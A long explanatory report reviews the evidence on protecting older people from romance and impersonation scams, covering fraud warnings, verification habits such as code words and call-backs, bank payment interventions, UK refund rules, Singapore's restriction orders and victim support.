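AI may replace human deceivers without adding victims, which is the simplest reason to expect little change. In the Myanmar operation where 87% of staff followed scripts, an LLM could take over much of the typing while the targets stayed the same. If the cost of labour had been limiting the number of targets, cheaper conversation should mean more victims. But if the limit was the number of people willing to answer a stranger and able to pay, operators would deceive the same people at a lower cost and would be the main beneficiaries.

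## Which verification habits protect people

Catching an impostor early should prevent much of the harm, but researchers have tested very few of the usual verification habits, such as ringing a relative back, and none during a real sustained impersonation. *Tackling Scams Against Older Adults*, from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), reports very little evaluation of any kind of fraud prevention. Most existing trials test warnings about ordinary scams. These warnings help somewhat, but their effect wears off.

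### Trials of warnings

The most realistic trials involve people who have already paid a scammer. In a 2014 experiment by Scheibe and colleagues, elderly volunteers phoned past victims of telemarketing fraud and warned them about a particular type of scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant called the victims with a mock scam. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, the caller told them that they qualified for a federal grant and that the company would help them apply for a $279 fee. They only had to accept a package containing the invoice.

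People who had been warned were less likely to accept a scam outright. A warning about the same scam also led more people to refuse flatly, but it no longer worked after four weeks. A warning about a different scam still had an effect at four weeks, but it led more people to accept with doubts. Someone who doubts an invoice may still pay it. The more relevant warning may have faded sooner because people remember the gist of a warning longer than its details, but the FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024) calls the evidence for this limited.

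The best recent trial, *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026), measured real behaviour among 2,253 victims of mail fraud. Working with the US Postal Inspection Service, the researchers posted warnings to some victims and nothing to others, then tracked who responded to another mail scam over four months. The warnings cut the share who responded by five percentage points, or one victim in 20.

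An earlier abstract, *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024), seems to describe the same trial. It reports that a single letter reduced repeat victimisation by 8.6%, while a letter followed by five more mailings reduced it by 22.4%. If the five-point reduction refers to the repeated mailings, about 22% of unwarned victims responded to another scam, compared with about 17% of those who got the full set. The researchers identified repeat victims from the return addresses on replies that inspectors had intercepted, so they would have missed anyone who paid a scammer by phone or online.

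Education can also make people better at judging investment offers, at least for a while. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) randomly gave 1,976 American adults a three-minute video about fraudsters' tactics, the same information as text, or nothing. Participants then rated how likely they would be to invest in several offers, on a scale from 1 to 10. People who had no lesson rated the fraudulent offers slightly higher than a legitimate one (5.4 versus 5.1). People who read the text rated the fraudulent offers 3.0 and the legitimate one 4.5. The video had a similar effect.

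The benefit of the training had disappeared after six months unless people got a reminder at three months. At six months, people with low financial literacy who had only read the text even thought a loss was less likely than untrained people did. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody had spent months chatting with the person selling the investment.

Other warnings have faded at similar or faster rates. The FTC's review describes the leaflet, the workplace-style training and the tutorial in this table.

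| Warning | When researchers tested it again | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet about technical support scams | 2 weeks | No benefit against a staged scam |
| Security awareness training | Within a month | Benefit gone |
| Phone warning about the same scam | 2 and 4 weeks | Worked at 2 weeks only |
| In-person tutorial on phishing emails | 6 months | Benefit gone |
| Video or text about investment fraud | 6 months | Benefit gone, unless people had a reminder at 3 months |

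A romance-baiting campaign can easily outlast all of these. If Ruth had read a leaflet in February, she might have forgotten it before Daniel's first text in March, and probably would have by the time he mentioned cryptocurrency in June.

### Better judgement or just more suspicion

A warning can reduce losses simply by making people distrust everything. In *Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026), 106 students and 108 older adults judged 24 emails, did one of three activities, and judged 24 more. One group read about the signs of a scam. Another also typed the signs out and clicked on them in three scam emails. These two groups called more emails scams but became no better at telling scams from genuine emails. Listeners have similarly begun to call more real voices fake.

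An earlier study by Clifford Robb and Stephen Wendel had a better result. *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, says they assigned more than 1,000 people to one of four short online programmes. Practising on simulated emails made people better at recognising scams, and the improvement was still there some days later. Reading tips did not help.

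The difference may come from the practice material. Robb and Wendel's participants judged both real and fake emails and learned after each one whether they were right. The participants at UCLA practised only on fakes, which shows what a scam looks like but not how it differs from a real message. This explanation is untested, and it is unclear how people could practise in the same way for a six-month courtship. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) have designed one possible format, in which older adults go through a simulated fraud, help a simulated victim or observe cases. Practising as the helper could be useful because a victim's friends often have to help.

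### Why warned people still pay

Knowing about a scam often isn't enough to protect people from it. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020) cites a Japanese police survey in which 70.7% of scam victims had known the scammers' method beforehand, yet 67.4% said the possibility of a scam never occurred to them at the time. Without the same figures for people who escaped, the survey can't show that such knowledge is useless.

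Daiku and colleagues tested whether distraction makes warnings less effective. They told some participants about an invented trick in which con artists use white letters on a black background to make readers gullible. All 162 participants then saw an advertisement for bottled water printed that way. Among those who read it carefully, the warning raised ratings of how manipulative the ad was from 4.2 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Among those who had to do sums while reading, the warning made almost no difference (4.35 to 4.47).

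Someone who hears her grandson crying is probably at least as distracted as someone doing arithmetic, so distraction may explain why warnings fail in a single emergency call. It explains much less about Ruth, who had hundreds of quiet evenings to think. She could have known all about investment scams without connecting them to Daniel, because she thought of him as her boyfriend.

People also tend to think scams happen to somebody else. In a survey cited by the FTC, 83% of respondents said others were more likely to be scammed than they were. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* cites a study of "It's Me" fraud, in which a caller poses as a relative. In that study, 95.2% of victims had been confident they would not be scammed.

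Warnings that appear when people pay don't require them to remember a habit, but victims can explain the warnings away. In the interviews for *Mental States*, 53% of scam victims had seen a warning from the payment platform. Some thought it was a general notice or a bug, and 12% asked the scammer about it.

A warning about a particular offer may work better than a general one. In an experiment in the Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, participants put 22% more money into AI-enhanced scams than into conventional ones. Teaching people about scams in advance cut investment in the AI-enhanced scams by 10%, while a simulated browser plug-in that flagged high-risk offers cut it by 31%. A real plug-in would first have to recognise the scam, which is harder when the trading site is new.

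### What separated people who paid from people who didn't

*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) is the largest survey to compare the two groups. The FINRA Investor Education Foundation, the Better Business Bureau's research institute and Stanford University surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Bureau. Of these, 47% had not engaged with the scammer, 30% had engaged but lost nothing, and 23% had lost money.

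People who engaged with a scam were more likely to lose money if they didn't discuss the offer with anyone at the time, or had nobody to discuss it with. One respondent said of their children, "they were pretty sure it was a scam." Victims were also lonelier on average, but the gap was small (4.5 compared with 4.0 on a scale from 3 to 9).

Talking to a friend probably helps prevent fraud, since the friend is calmer and has no attachment to the scammer. But people who already have doubts are more likely to mention the offer to a friend, and they might have escaped without the conversation. Among people who engaged with a scammer and lost nothing, 71% said they had felt that something wasn't right.

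People who had already heard of the particular scam were also less likely to lose money to it. Of those people, 9% lost money, compared with 34% of the others. The true difference could be smaller, because someone who has just lost money may prefer to say that they had never heard of the scam.

The survey can't show how much it helped when a cashier, bank teller or other employee stepped in. Of the people who reported such an intervention, 51% avoided losing money, which DeLiema and colleagues find promising, compared with about 57% of everyone who had engaged with a scammer (30 out of every 53). But employees usually step in when a customer is about to pay, so their cases are harder than average.

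The survey is a poor guide to long deceptions because its most common scams involved technical support, fake tax demands, phishing and online shopping. Investment fraud made up less than 2% of the sample. A daughter who hears about a fake tax demand only has to correct a mistake, but Ruth's daughter would have to argue against someone her mother loves. Jean Booth's friends and Abigail's daughter recognised the scams but could not persuade the victims.

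### What older people already do

LaRubbio and colleagues ran six focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility in the northeastern United States. They asked how participants protected themselves against deepfake calls that imitate a relative. Many had learned their habits from younger family members.

Some participants ignored unknown callers. One had been advised by a grandson that anyone with something important to say would leave a message. Some who did this missed important information, including urgent medical notifications, and missing those could do an 85-year-old more harm than a scam call. Others said they would call the relative directly. One planned to ask the caller who else in the family knew about the emergency, and then phone that person. Participants recognized that these checks would fail if nobody answered.

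Several families had agreed on code words. Others relied on questions, and one participant described using one against a real scammer. When the caller said she ought to know his name, she replied that she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up.

Focus group participants thought shared knowledge gave strong protection, but LaRubbio and colleagues recorded only what people believed and remembered doing. They did not test whether anyone would think of the code word during a frightening call. The seven-pair study of cloned voices did not test this either, because its participants proposed code words only after the call.

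Grandchildren have their own reason to help because of dual victimization: protecting Ruth from a copy of Tom's voice also protects Tom. LaRubbio and colleagues suggest that schools could teach teenagers to agree on a code word with older relatives, and that social media campaigns could prompt the conversation. They think family advice helped because people received it before a scammer contacted them.

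### How the habits compare

The table lists habits roughly in order of the evidence that they protect people, strongest first. Some habits low in the table may still be effective. Calling back, for example, has hardly been studied, but there are good reasons to expect it to work.

| Habit | Best evidence | Cloned relative | Celebrity | Invented partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in advance how to end a call | People with a plan were less receptive to a later staged scam | Helps, if a call back follows | Helps only before attachment forms | Helps only before attachment forms |
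| Consulting someone else | Survey, though doubt may explain the link | Helps | Helps early on | Helps early on |
| Ignoring unknown numbers | Survey of Japanese victims, who tended to pick up at once | Fails if the caller fakes the relative's number | Blocks some first contacts | Blocks "wrong number" texts, not dating-app matches |
| Calling back on a known number | Focus groups and single cases | Works if someone answers | Rarely possible | Fails |
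| Code word or family question | Focus groups and single cases | Works if secret and remembered | Not possible | Fails |
| Never sending money to someone you haven't met | Single cases | Doesn't apply | Prevents the loss, not the attachment | Prevents the loss, not the attachment |
| Reverse image search | Single cases | Doesn't apply | Misleading | Works for some stolen photos |
| Asking for a video call | Single cases, many of them failures | Weak | Weak | Weak |
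| Listening for flaws | Experiments showing poor accuracy | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |

A check is useful only if impostors fail it more often than genuine people do. The next table uses invented percentages to show how much this matters.

| Check | Genuine person passes | Impostor passes | Genuine rate divided by impostor rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video call before live face-swapping | 90% | 30% | 3 |
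| Video call with good face-swapping | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Code word agreed with Tom | 80% | 1% | 80 |

If a caller is equally likely to be real or fake beforehand, passing the old video test makes him three times as likely to be real as fake. Ruth learns nothing if he passes the new one. A correct code word is very strong evidence that the caller is Tom, even though the real Tom forgets it one time in five.

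**Listening for flaws** gives only weak evidence of whether a voice is real. Even in three more favourable studies cited in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), listeners judged only about 72% or 73% of recordings correctly. A glitch is a good reason to check further, but not hearing one is little evidence that the voice is real.

**Asking for a video call** used to expose many impostors because they had to make excuses. Live face-swapping makes this check much less useful, and a successful call can reassure someone who had good reason for doubt. Arshad describes a finance worker in Hong Kong who suspected a phishing attempt in 2024, then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues. They were all fake, and the worker paid out about $25.6 million. Visual checks also exclude some people. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed 16 blind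 and low-vision people, for whom selfie-based identity checks are often hard to complete alone.

**Reverse image search** looks for other copies of a picture online. A match under another name is strong evidence that the photo was stolen, as when Ruth found the Portuguese dentist. Finding no match is only weak evidence that the person is real, since the photo may be private or AI-made. If the impostor is posing as a celebrity, the search finds the real celebrity, which may seem to confirm the story. Victims can also explain a match away, as Booth did when Donnie said that someone was stealing his pictures.

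**Calling back** works because a scammer can make Tom's number appear on Ruth's screen but normally can't answer when she dials it. The hard part is getting off the phone. Deborah Del Mastro followed the fake kidnapper's orders for five hours before she called her daughter. Planning how to end a call may help. The FTC's review cites a 2003 AARP study in which people who had made their own plan for getting off a telemarketing call responded less to a later staged solicitation. In the same research, telling people to picture a caller as a man in a black ski mask did not help.

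**A code word** should be impossible to find online or learn in conversation. In Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, an editor took hers from a funny story about her father's childhood, but wasn't sure her family would remember it. Another staff member uses an authenticator app, which regularly produces a new six-digit code. One friend asks for the number, the other gives the first three digits, and the first friend replies with the last three. Nobody has to remember a word, and a scammer can't use an old code.

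Tom may forget the right answer and cause a false alarm. If the caller is equally likely to be real or fake, the percentages above imply about a 17% chance that a caller who answers wrongly is Tom. After a wrong answer, Ruth should therefore call Tom back rather than assume he is safe at work.

A long relationship with an invented person can also weaken the checks people use to confirm a relative's identity. Ruth told Daniel about her dog, her operation and Tom's new car. By September he could have answered most ordinary questions about the family, and he might have got the code word from her by asking how her family protects itself from scams.

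**Consulting a third person** works only if the deceiver doesn't control that person. Kirat Assi consulted Bobby's friends and relatives, but her cousin was impersonating them all. Someone the victim knew before the relationship is safer, and it is best to agree early on when to consult them. Ruth and her daughter could have agreed years ago to talk before either of them moved more than $1,000 to a new account. The daughter would then be keeping an old agreement instead of attacking Daniel.

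**Ignoring unknown numbers** would have stopped the campaign against Ruth, which began when she politely answered a stranger's text. *Watching Your Wallet* (Vasconcelos, 2026) reports AARP research in which 22% of American adults answered calls from unknown numbers at least half the time, and 12% responded to texts from numbers they didn't recognise. Letting calls go to voicemail has fewer drawbacks than blocking them, if the person checks the messages. But the habit doesn't help on a dating app, where the point is to talk to strangers.

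**Never sending money to someone you haven't met** doesn't require anyone to judge whether a face or voice is real. Adam Pratter told The Journal that he sent money to a dating-app contact who claimed to be deployed overseas and short of food money, and realised it was a scam only when the requests kept coming. The rule would have stopped the first payment. It needs to cover investments too, since Ruth sent Daniel no money but put all of hers into a trading site he recommended. There seems to be no trial of this rule. Even if it worked perfectly, victims could still spend months attached to someone who doesn't exist, like the four people in Whitty and Buchanan's study who paid nothing.

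### Why a code word can't verify an invented partner

Suppose Ruth and Daniel had agreed on the word "lighthouse" in April, and he gave it correctly when she asked for it in September. She would know that she was talking to the same person as in April, or to somebody with access to the same notes, but she still wouldn't know whether he was a marine engineer called Daniel.

A shared secret can only link a caller to the person who first received it. That helps with Tom, whom Ruth has known since he was born, but the "Daniel" who received the secret was already the impostor. He passes the test as often as a real Daniel would, so the ratio in the earlier table would be 1. In a scam compound, where workers hand victims over to one another, they would add "lighthouse" to Ruth's file.

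Calling back has the same flaw if Daniel supplied the number. So does asking for his passport, his sister's email address or a colleague who can vouch for him. Ruth needs evidence from a source that Daniel didn't give her. She could look up his supposed employer's phone number herself and ask for him, though this would fail if he were using a real employee's name. Meeting in person would give her stronger evidence. They should meet in a public place near her home, with her daughter there, because the three women in Whitty and Buchanan's study who travelled to Ghana ended up as prisoners.

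Celebrity impersonation is slightly different, because the real person exists but shares no secret with the victim. Maria couldn't have agreed on a code word with Dubai's actual crown prince. She might have written to his official account, but famous people receive too many messages to answer them all, and the impostor could say that the staff who run it know nothing about the romance. A more useful check is to ask why a prince would need money from a domestic worker.

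### Software that checks the caller

Software could do the work of a code word without anyone having to remember it under stress. Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *CALLSHIELD*, describe a system that hides data in the sound of an ordinary phone call. In outline, it would work like this for Ruth and Tom:

1. At a family dinner, their phones exchange a secret digital key.
2. When someone later rings as Tom, Ruth's phone hides a challenge in the call's audio, adding one bit of data to each 40-millisecond slice.
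3. The caller's phone combines the challenge with the secret key to calculate a response, and hides that in the caller's speech.
4. Ruth's phone does the same calculation. If the answers match, the caller's phone has the key.

The system doesn't judge the voice, so even a perfect clone doesn't help an attacker. It needs no internet connection, but the exchange takes 63 seconds on average because it carries only 25 bits a second and resends messages that arrive damaged. In tests it authenticated more than 99.2% of genuine callers on clear audio and over 95% under common distortions, and it never accepted an attacker who lacked the key.

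Those failures matter because genuine calls from grandchildren are much more common than fake ones. Out of 1,000 real calls, about eight would fail the check on clear audio, and up to 50 on poor lines. If Ruth received one cloned call in the same period, most of the failed checks would come from the real Tom. When a check fails, she should ring back, as she would if he forgot the code word.

Families could use CallShield only if both phones had the software and had exchanged a key in advance. Phone makers would probably have to build it in, since ordinary apps have limited access to call audio, and different makers would have to agree on one standard. Relatives who find phones difficult would need someone to set it up for them. Even then, it would fail when Tom rings from a borrowed phone or a police station, which is when a genuine emergency call is most likely to look suspicious.

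*Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) proposes a smartphone system that ties the speech on a call to the caller's physical movements while speaking, so that a caller can't simply play a cloned voice into the line. The paper notes that proving someone is speaking live doesn't prove who they are. A scam worker who called Ruth as Daniel in his own voice would presumably pass, because he would really be speaking. CallShield wouldn't help her either, since he could exchange a key with her as easily as agree on a code word.

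## How institutions respond and how victims recover

None of these checks stops people from sending money to an invented partner they already love. The victim's bank usually has the next chance to intervene, followed by the police and the health service. There is a fair amount of evidence on how much money these institutions save or return, but much less on whether victims feel better.

### Stopping the payment

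AARP's online course BankSafe trains staff at American banks and credit unions to prevent the exploitation of older customers. Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* describes a six-month pilot. According to McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, AARP and the university said that exploitation "greatly declined" with the training. AARP created the course and its programme director co-wrote the research, so an independent test would be more convincing.

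In Britain, the Banking Protocol trains branch staff to recognise a customer who may be in the middle of a fraud and to call the police. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of fraud in 2025. Staff made 12,034 emergency calls, an average of about £4,900 saved per call, and police made 136 arrests. In one case, roofers had already taken £16,000 from two vulnerable customers and wanted another £15,000. They followed the customers to the bank and waited outside in their van, where police arrested them.

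Ruth would be harder to help than the customers in that case, who called the roofers very pushy, because she would be defending a man she loved. The £58.8 million figure also has no comparison group. Some customers would have changed their minds anyway, and others may have gone home and paid by phone.

The scheme depends on victims visiting a branch, and few do. In *authorised push payment fraud*, a fraudster tricks someone into making a bank transfer. Victims made 79% of these payments through mobile apps in 2025 and only 1% in branches, although the branch payments were larger and accounted for 6% of the losses. Romance fraud gives banks several chances to notice, because victims make 9.7 payments on average, more than in any other type. But the first payments are usually small and look much like ordinary payments to a new friend.

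Minnesota lets banks hold an older customer's transactions for three weeks if they believe someone is exploiting that customer. DeLiema (2025), in *Financial Autonomy Versus Financial Safety*, counted 638 investigations in 2024 that followed referrals for a hold, twice as many as in 2022. Banks imposed a hold in 19% of the investigations, which protected $8 million, or roughly $66,000 per hold if all of that money belongs to 2024.

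DeLiema's team then interviewed 12 customers or their representatives, who said the perpetrators couldn't take their money during the hold. They were also angry with their banks and mistrusted them. Gao, DeLiema and Bindra (2025), in *Financial Protection vs Autonomy*, seem to describe the same 12 interviews more favourably, reporting that more than half of the participants appreciated the bank's intention. The hold left a few unable to get money for daily expenses, without their credit cards or struggling to open an account elsewhere.

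Participants also felt anxious, depressed, ashamed and lonely. Fraud alone can cause all of that, so the interviews can't show how much the hold added. Participants wanted the bank to explain what it was doing and offer some emotional support, which suggests an inexpensive improvement. A patient fraudster can wait out a three-week hold, which is short compared with a six-month romance.

### Refunds in Britain

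Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Victims must claim within 13 months of the payment. Firms can deduct up to £100, cap refunds at £85,000 and refuse customers who took too little care. Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that no other country requires such refunds.

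By the end of March 2026, victims had got back £316 million, or 88% of the losses in eligible claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Firms closed 82% of claims within five working days, which may help victims' health as well as their finances. The Australian investors in Balcombe's study slept badly during the month or two they waited to hear whether their banks could recall the money.

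The 88% figure excludes claims that firms judged ineligible, many of which probably come from long deceptions. The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to get a fuller count, and the table shows its figure alongside the others.

| Losses counted | Source | Share refunded |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that met the rules, October 2024 to March 2026 | Payment Systems Regulator | 88% |
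| All confirmed frauds of this kind within the UK, after the rules began | Frontier Economics | 65% (54% before) |
| Romance fraud cases from 2025, including payments abroad | UK Finance | 67% |
| Investment fraud cases from 2025, including payments abroad | UK Finance | 48% |

Romance-baiting victims may do worse than any of these averages. Suppose Ruth lived in Leeds and had lost £84,000 by moving £60,000 to a cryptocurrency exchange, wiring £14,000 abroad and sending £10,000 to another British account. The rules would cover only the £10,000, although her bank could choose to refund more.

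The 13-month limit could also exclude people who believed in a relationship for years. Frontier Economics cites evidence that victims may take up to 18 months on average to report investment fraud. The figure comes from 594 cases handled by Refundee, a firm that represents victims, and people may be more likely to seek such help when a claim is difficult.

A victim's chance of a refund depends heavily on their bank. Refund rates ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, though differences in record-keeping explain part of the gap. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had been careless, while others never used that reason. Two people who believed in the same persona and made the same payments could therefore get very different refund decisions.

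The rules may also prevent fraud, because each refund costs the firms money. Frontier Economics found that monthly losses were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms with the worst records improved most, which Frontier Economics takes as a sign that the rules worked. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, since a firm that has an unusually bad year tends to do better the next. But the firms also said in interviews that the rules had led them to strengthen their controls, so the rules probably caused some of the improvement.

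Whether the rules prevented any sustained impersonation is much less clear. To compare the periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only frauds that victims reported within six months, which leaves out anyone who was still deceived at that point. UK Finance recorded 6,335 romance fraud cases in 2025, up 22% and the highest number so far, with losses of £39.2 million. In its reply to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) noted that it counts cases when firms close them, so some of the payments date from before the new rules. Fraudsters may also have moved to routes that the rules don't cover. Between 2023 and 2025, losses on payments abroad rose from about £21 million to £60 million, and losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million.

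The evidence on mental health is weaker still. Frontier Economics suggests that about 29,600 fewer people a year may suffer long-term emotional harm. It multiplied an estimated 34,800 fewer cases by 85%, the share of surveyed victims who reported long-term effects. Nobody measured those people's health. Most frauds of this kind involve goods that never arrive, so the distress they cause is a poor guide to the distress of someone deceived by a fake romantic partner.

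In the Payment Systems Regulator's survey *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* (2025), half of the victims who got a refund said they trusted their bank more, compared with about a third of those who didn't get one. This is limited evidence that refunds increase trust, because people with simple cases may have been both more likely to get refunds and less upset to begin with. The survey found that 49% of victims never tried to get their money back and 71% didn't know about the reimbursement policy.

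Both UK Finance and Frontier Economics accept that a refund doesn't end the emotional harm. A refund also doesn't help people like Hunter Bigham, whose photographs the fraudsters use. About 66% of cases in Britain start online, yet only payment firms have to reimburse victims. In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the Payment Systems Regulator promised new data by the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to reach victims.

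### Singapore's power to restrict a victim's account

Singapore's police can stop scam victims from sending money even when the victims insist. The Protection from Scams Act 2025 took effect on 1 July 2025. It lets an officer order banks to restrict a person's accounts and credit if the officer reasonably believes the person will send money to a scammer, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). An order lasts 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times, to a total of about six months. The person can still withdraw money for daily living.

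Singapore's government calls the orders a last resort. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that a minister defended the law by citing the case of a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover.

Police had issued only 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force, and police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed likely to pay. The other two had lasted the maximum time allowed. Police presumably kept extending those two because they thought the danger remained, so months without access to their savings may not have changed these people's minds. The ministry's answer doesn't cover what they did with their money afterwards.

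Scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). A dozen orders can't account for much of that drop. The police credit other measures, including directives to Apple, Google and Meta about impersonation scams. The government has since proposed new powers to disable suspected scam accounts, which would restrict the fraudster instead of the victim (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Second Reading of the Scams Countermeasures and Other Matters Bill*).

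The main objection to the restriction orders is that adults are entitled to spend their own money, even unwisely. The police could also mistake a real partner for a scammer. An order stays in force during an appeal, and the Commissioner of Police, who heads the force that imposed the order, has the final say, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025*.

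One reply is that a deceived person isn't getting what she chose. Ruth wanted to invest with Daniel, who doesn't exist, so stopping her payment arguably respects her wishes better than letting it through. This argument is persuasive for victims who would stop paying if they knew the truth, but it fails for the two people in Whitty and Buchanan's study who knew the relationship was false and would have paid to keep it. There may still be good reason to block their payments, because the money can support compounds that hold trafficked workers. But that reason concerns other people's welfare, so a government that relies on it should not claim to be protecting the victim's own choice.

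A police order freezing a victim's account could also do psychological harm. If a fraudster has already turned her against outsiders, the order would seem to prove him right. The Minnesota interviews suggest that some people would be grateful and others furious. There seems to be no published study of how people in Singapore reacted to such orders.

### Australia's duties on companies

Australia's Parliament passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. Companies that fail to do so can face fines of up to A$50 million, and victims can seek compensation from them. Balcombe notes that in Britain, by contrast, a bank usually has to reimburse the victim whether or not it did anything wrong.

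Ruth might therefore have a claim in Australia against the platform where she met Daniel, which she wouldn't have in Britain. But she would have to show that a company had failed in its duty, and arguing over what each company should have noticed could take months. The detailed duties also depend on codes for each industry, so passing the Act did not by itself give victims a quick route to compensation. There seem to be no Australian results yet to compare with Britain's.

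Under the older system, the investors in Balcombe's study felt that their banks and the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which handles disputes with financial firms, had shown them little empathy or real consideration. Those who lost heavily said this made their anxiety and depression worse. Someone who has lost a great deal may judge any refusal harshly, so these accounts don't prove that the complaints process caused the extra distress. They are still a reason to prefer fast decisions, even when a claim is refused.

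### Reporting to the police

The fullest interviews about reporting come from Australia. For *The reporting experiences and support needs of victims of online fraud* (2016), Cross, Richards and Smith interviewed 80 people who had each lost at least A$10,000 and reported it. Many said that agencies passed them from one to another, and that officials blamed them or showed no interest. Often they only wanted somebody to listen, treat the fraud as a crime and be honest about the chances of getting the money back.

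Blame from an official can do more harm than the same remark from a neighbour, because it seems to confirm what many victims already think about themselves. It may also discourage them from telling anyone else. The 80 interviews can't measure how much distress official blame adds, since all participants had suffered large losses and there was no comparison with victims whom officials had treated well.

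*Cybervictimization of Adults With Long-term Conditions*, a small survey of online victimisation in general, found similar results. Of its 52 respondents, 20 had contacted the police, and 13 of those 20 rated the help they got as poor. Respondents rated health professionals more highly, with 10 of the 22 who had approached one describing the help as very good.

Police can help victims without recovering any money. A detective traced the 25 victims in Balcombe's study across Australia and put them in touch with each other. They compared notes about their banks, and a few found comfort in talking to people who had been through the same thing. Other contact with the police went less well, and some victims waited up to two years for an investigation.

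Many people need help before they are sure a crime has taken place. In *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately*, Chanenson, Matthews and colleagues (2026) analysed 405 Reddit posts by people asking for help with 12 types of scam. The researchers, most of them at Google, started with 637,600 posts, used an LLM to find those about scams, then selected the final set by hand. They identified five feelings that scammers exploited: fear, guilt or the wish to do good, trust, hope, and belonging.

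Chanenson and colleagues also sorted the requests into four needs: making sense of what was happening, advice on what to do, emotional support, and action by another person or organisation. A crime report mainly serves the last. Jean Booth had doubts for months before she went to the police, and a service that would discuss whether Donnie was real might have suited her better during that time.

The Reddit study can't show how common each need is, or whether help worked. It also misses people who have no doubts, since they have no reason to post. A worried relative may be the first to ask for help on their behalf.

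### Treatment and support

Until recently there was almost no research on treating older victims of any crime. The review *Psychological Distress and Interventions for Older Victims of Crime* found only four studies, all small tests of whether a treatment was practical, including one that described a single patient.

The largest trial since then, reported in *The VIP trial* (Serfaty, Satchell and colleagues, 2025), tested *cognitive behavioural therapy* (CBT), which helps people question unhelpful thoughts and change the habits that follow from them. Two other kinds of support are designed for fraud victims. The SAFE programme in Detroit offers free coaching on credit problems, reporting and debt collection. *The Impact of Financial Coaching on Health and Finances* (Lichtenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2020) studied an early group of its clients, and *Successful Aging Thru Financial Empowerment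 (SAFE)* (Hall and Lichtenberg, 2025) studied a larger one. *The Role of Online Peer Support Groups* (Lawrence, 2025) describes the online groups that the charity FightCybercrime runs for romance fraud victims.

| Support | People studied | Comparison group | Mental health | Money | Fraud victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT (Serfaty and colleagues) | 131 distressed crime victims aged 65 and over | Usual care, assigned at random | No overall benefit | Not a goal of the therapy | Only 3, not analysed separately |
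| SAFE coaching (Lichtenberg and colleagues) | 20 older clients | 20 other older people, not assigned at random | Anxiety fell among clients but not in the comparison group | Saved or returned for nearly 65% of clients | All clients, with scams and identity theft combined |
| SAFE coaching (Hall and Lichtenberg) | 115 older clients | None | Less stress after six months | No figure given | All clients, with different kinds of exploitation combined |
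| Peer support (Lawrence) | 67 group members | None | No measure of symptoms; 87% said the group provided valuable resources | No figure given | All, from romance fraud |

The CBT trial doesn't show that therapy is ineffective. It offered up to ten sessions through a mental health charity, but 23 of the 65 people assigned to therapy either had none or had no record of receiving it. Independent raters listened to 16 sessions and judged only two competent. The trial ended early, with 131 participants instead of the planned 226, and the main analysis included only 88.

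Three months after therapy began, the two groups' scores for depression and anxiety differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from a benefit of 0.39 to a harm of 0.31, so the trial can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. The therapy seemed to help the 27 burglary victims in the analysis, but the researchers looked at several subgroups, and one could easily show a benefit by chance. Panca, Serfaty and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness of a victim improvement package*, put the therapy's cost at £1,330 per person and found no gain in quality of life.

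The trial provides almost no evidence about victims of sustained impersonation. Only three participants were fraud victims, two in the therapy group and one in the other. The trial also excluded crimes within relationships of trust, such as domestic violence and abuse by a carer, so participants had mostly suffered burglary or theft. Good evidence supports CBT for depression in general, and a depressed fraud victim has no special reason to avoid it, but it isn't known whether CBT helps with grief for someone who never existed.

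The SAFE results are more encouraging, but they come from a weaker design. *The Impact of Financial Coaching on Older Adult Victims of Financial Exploitation* (Hall, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) is a fuller version of the first comparison. The comparison group seems to have been older people in the same area who had not been exploited, and they were healthier to begin with. People who ask for help when they are very anxious tend to become less anxious over the next six months anyway. The study would have needed a group of victims who received no coaching to show how much of the improvement came from SAFE.

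Coaching may work by fixing the practical problem. In Madrid, fraud victims' distress rose with the damage to their finances, so a client who gets some money back or stops a debt collector from calling may well feel calmer. If so, coaching would help Ruth more with the mortgage than with how much she misses Daniel.

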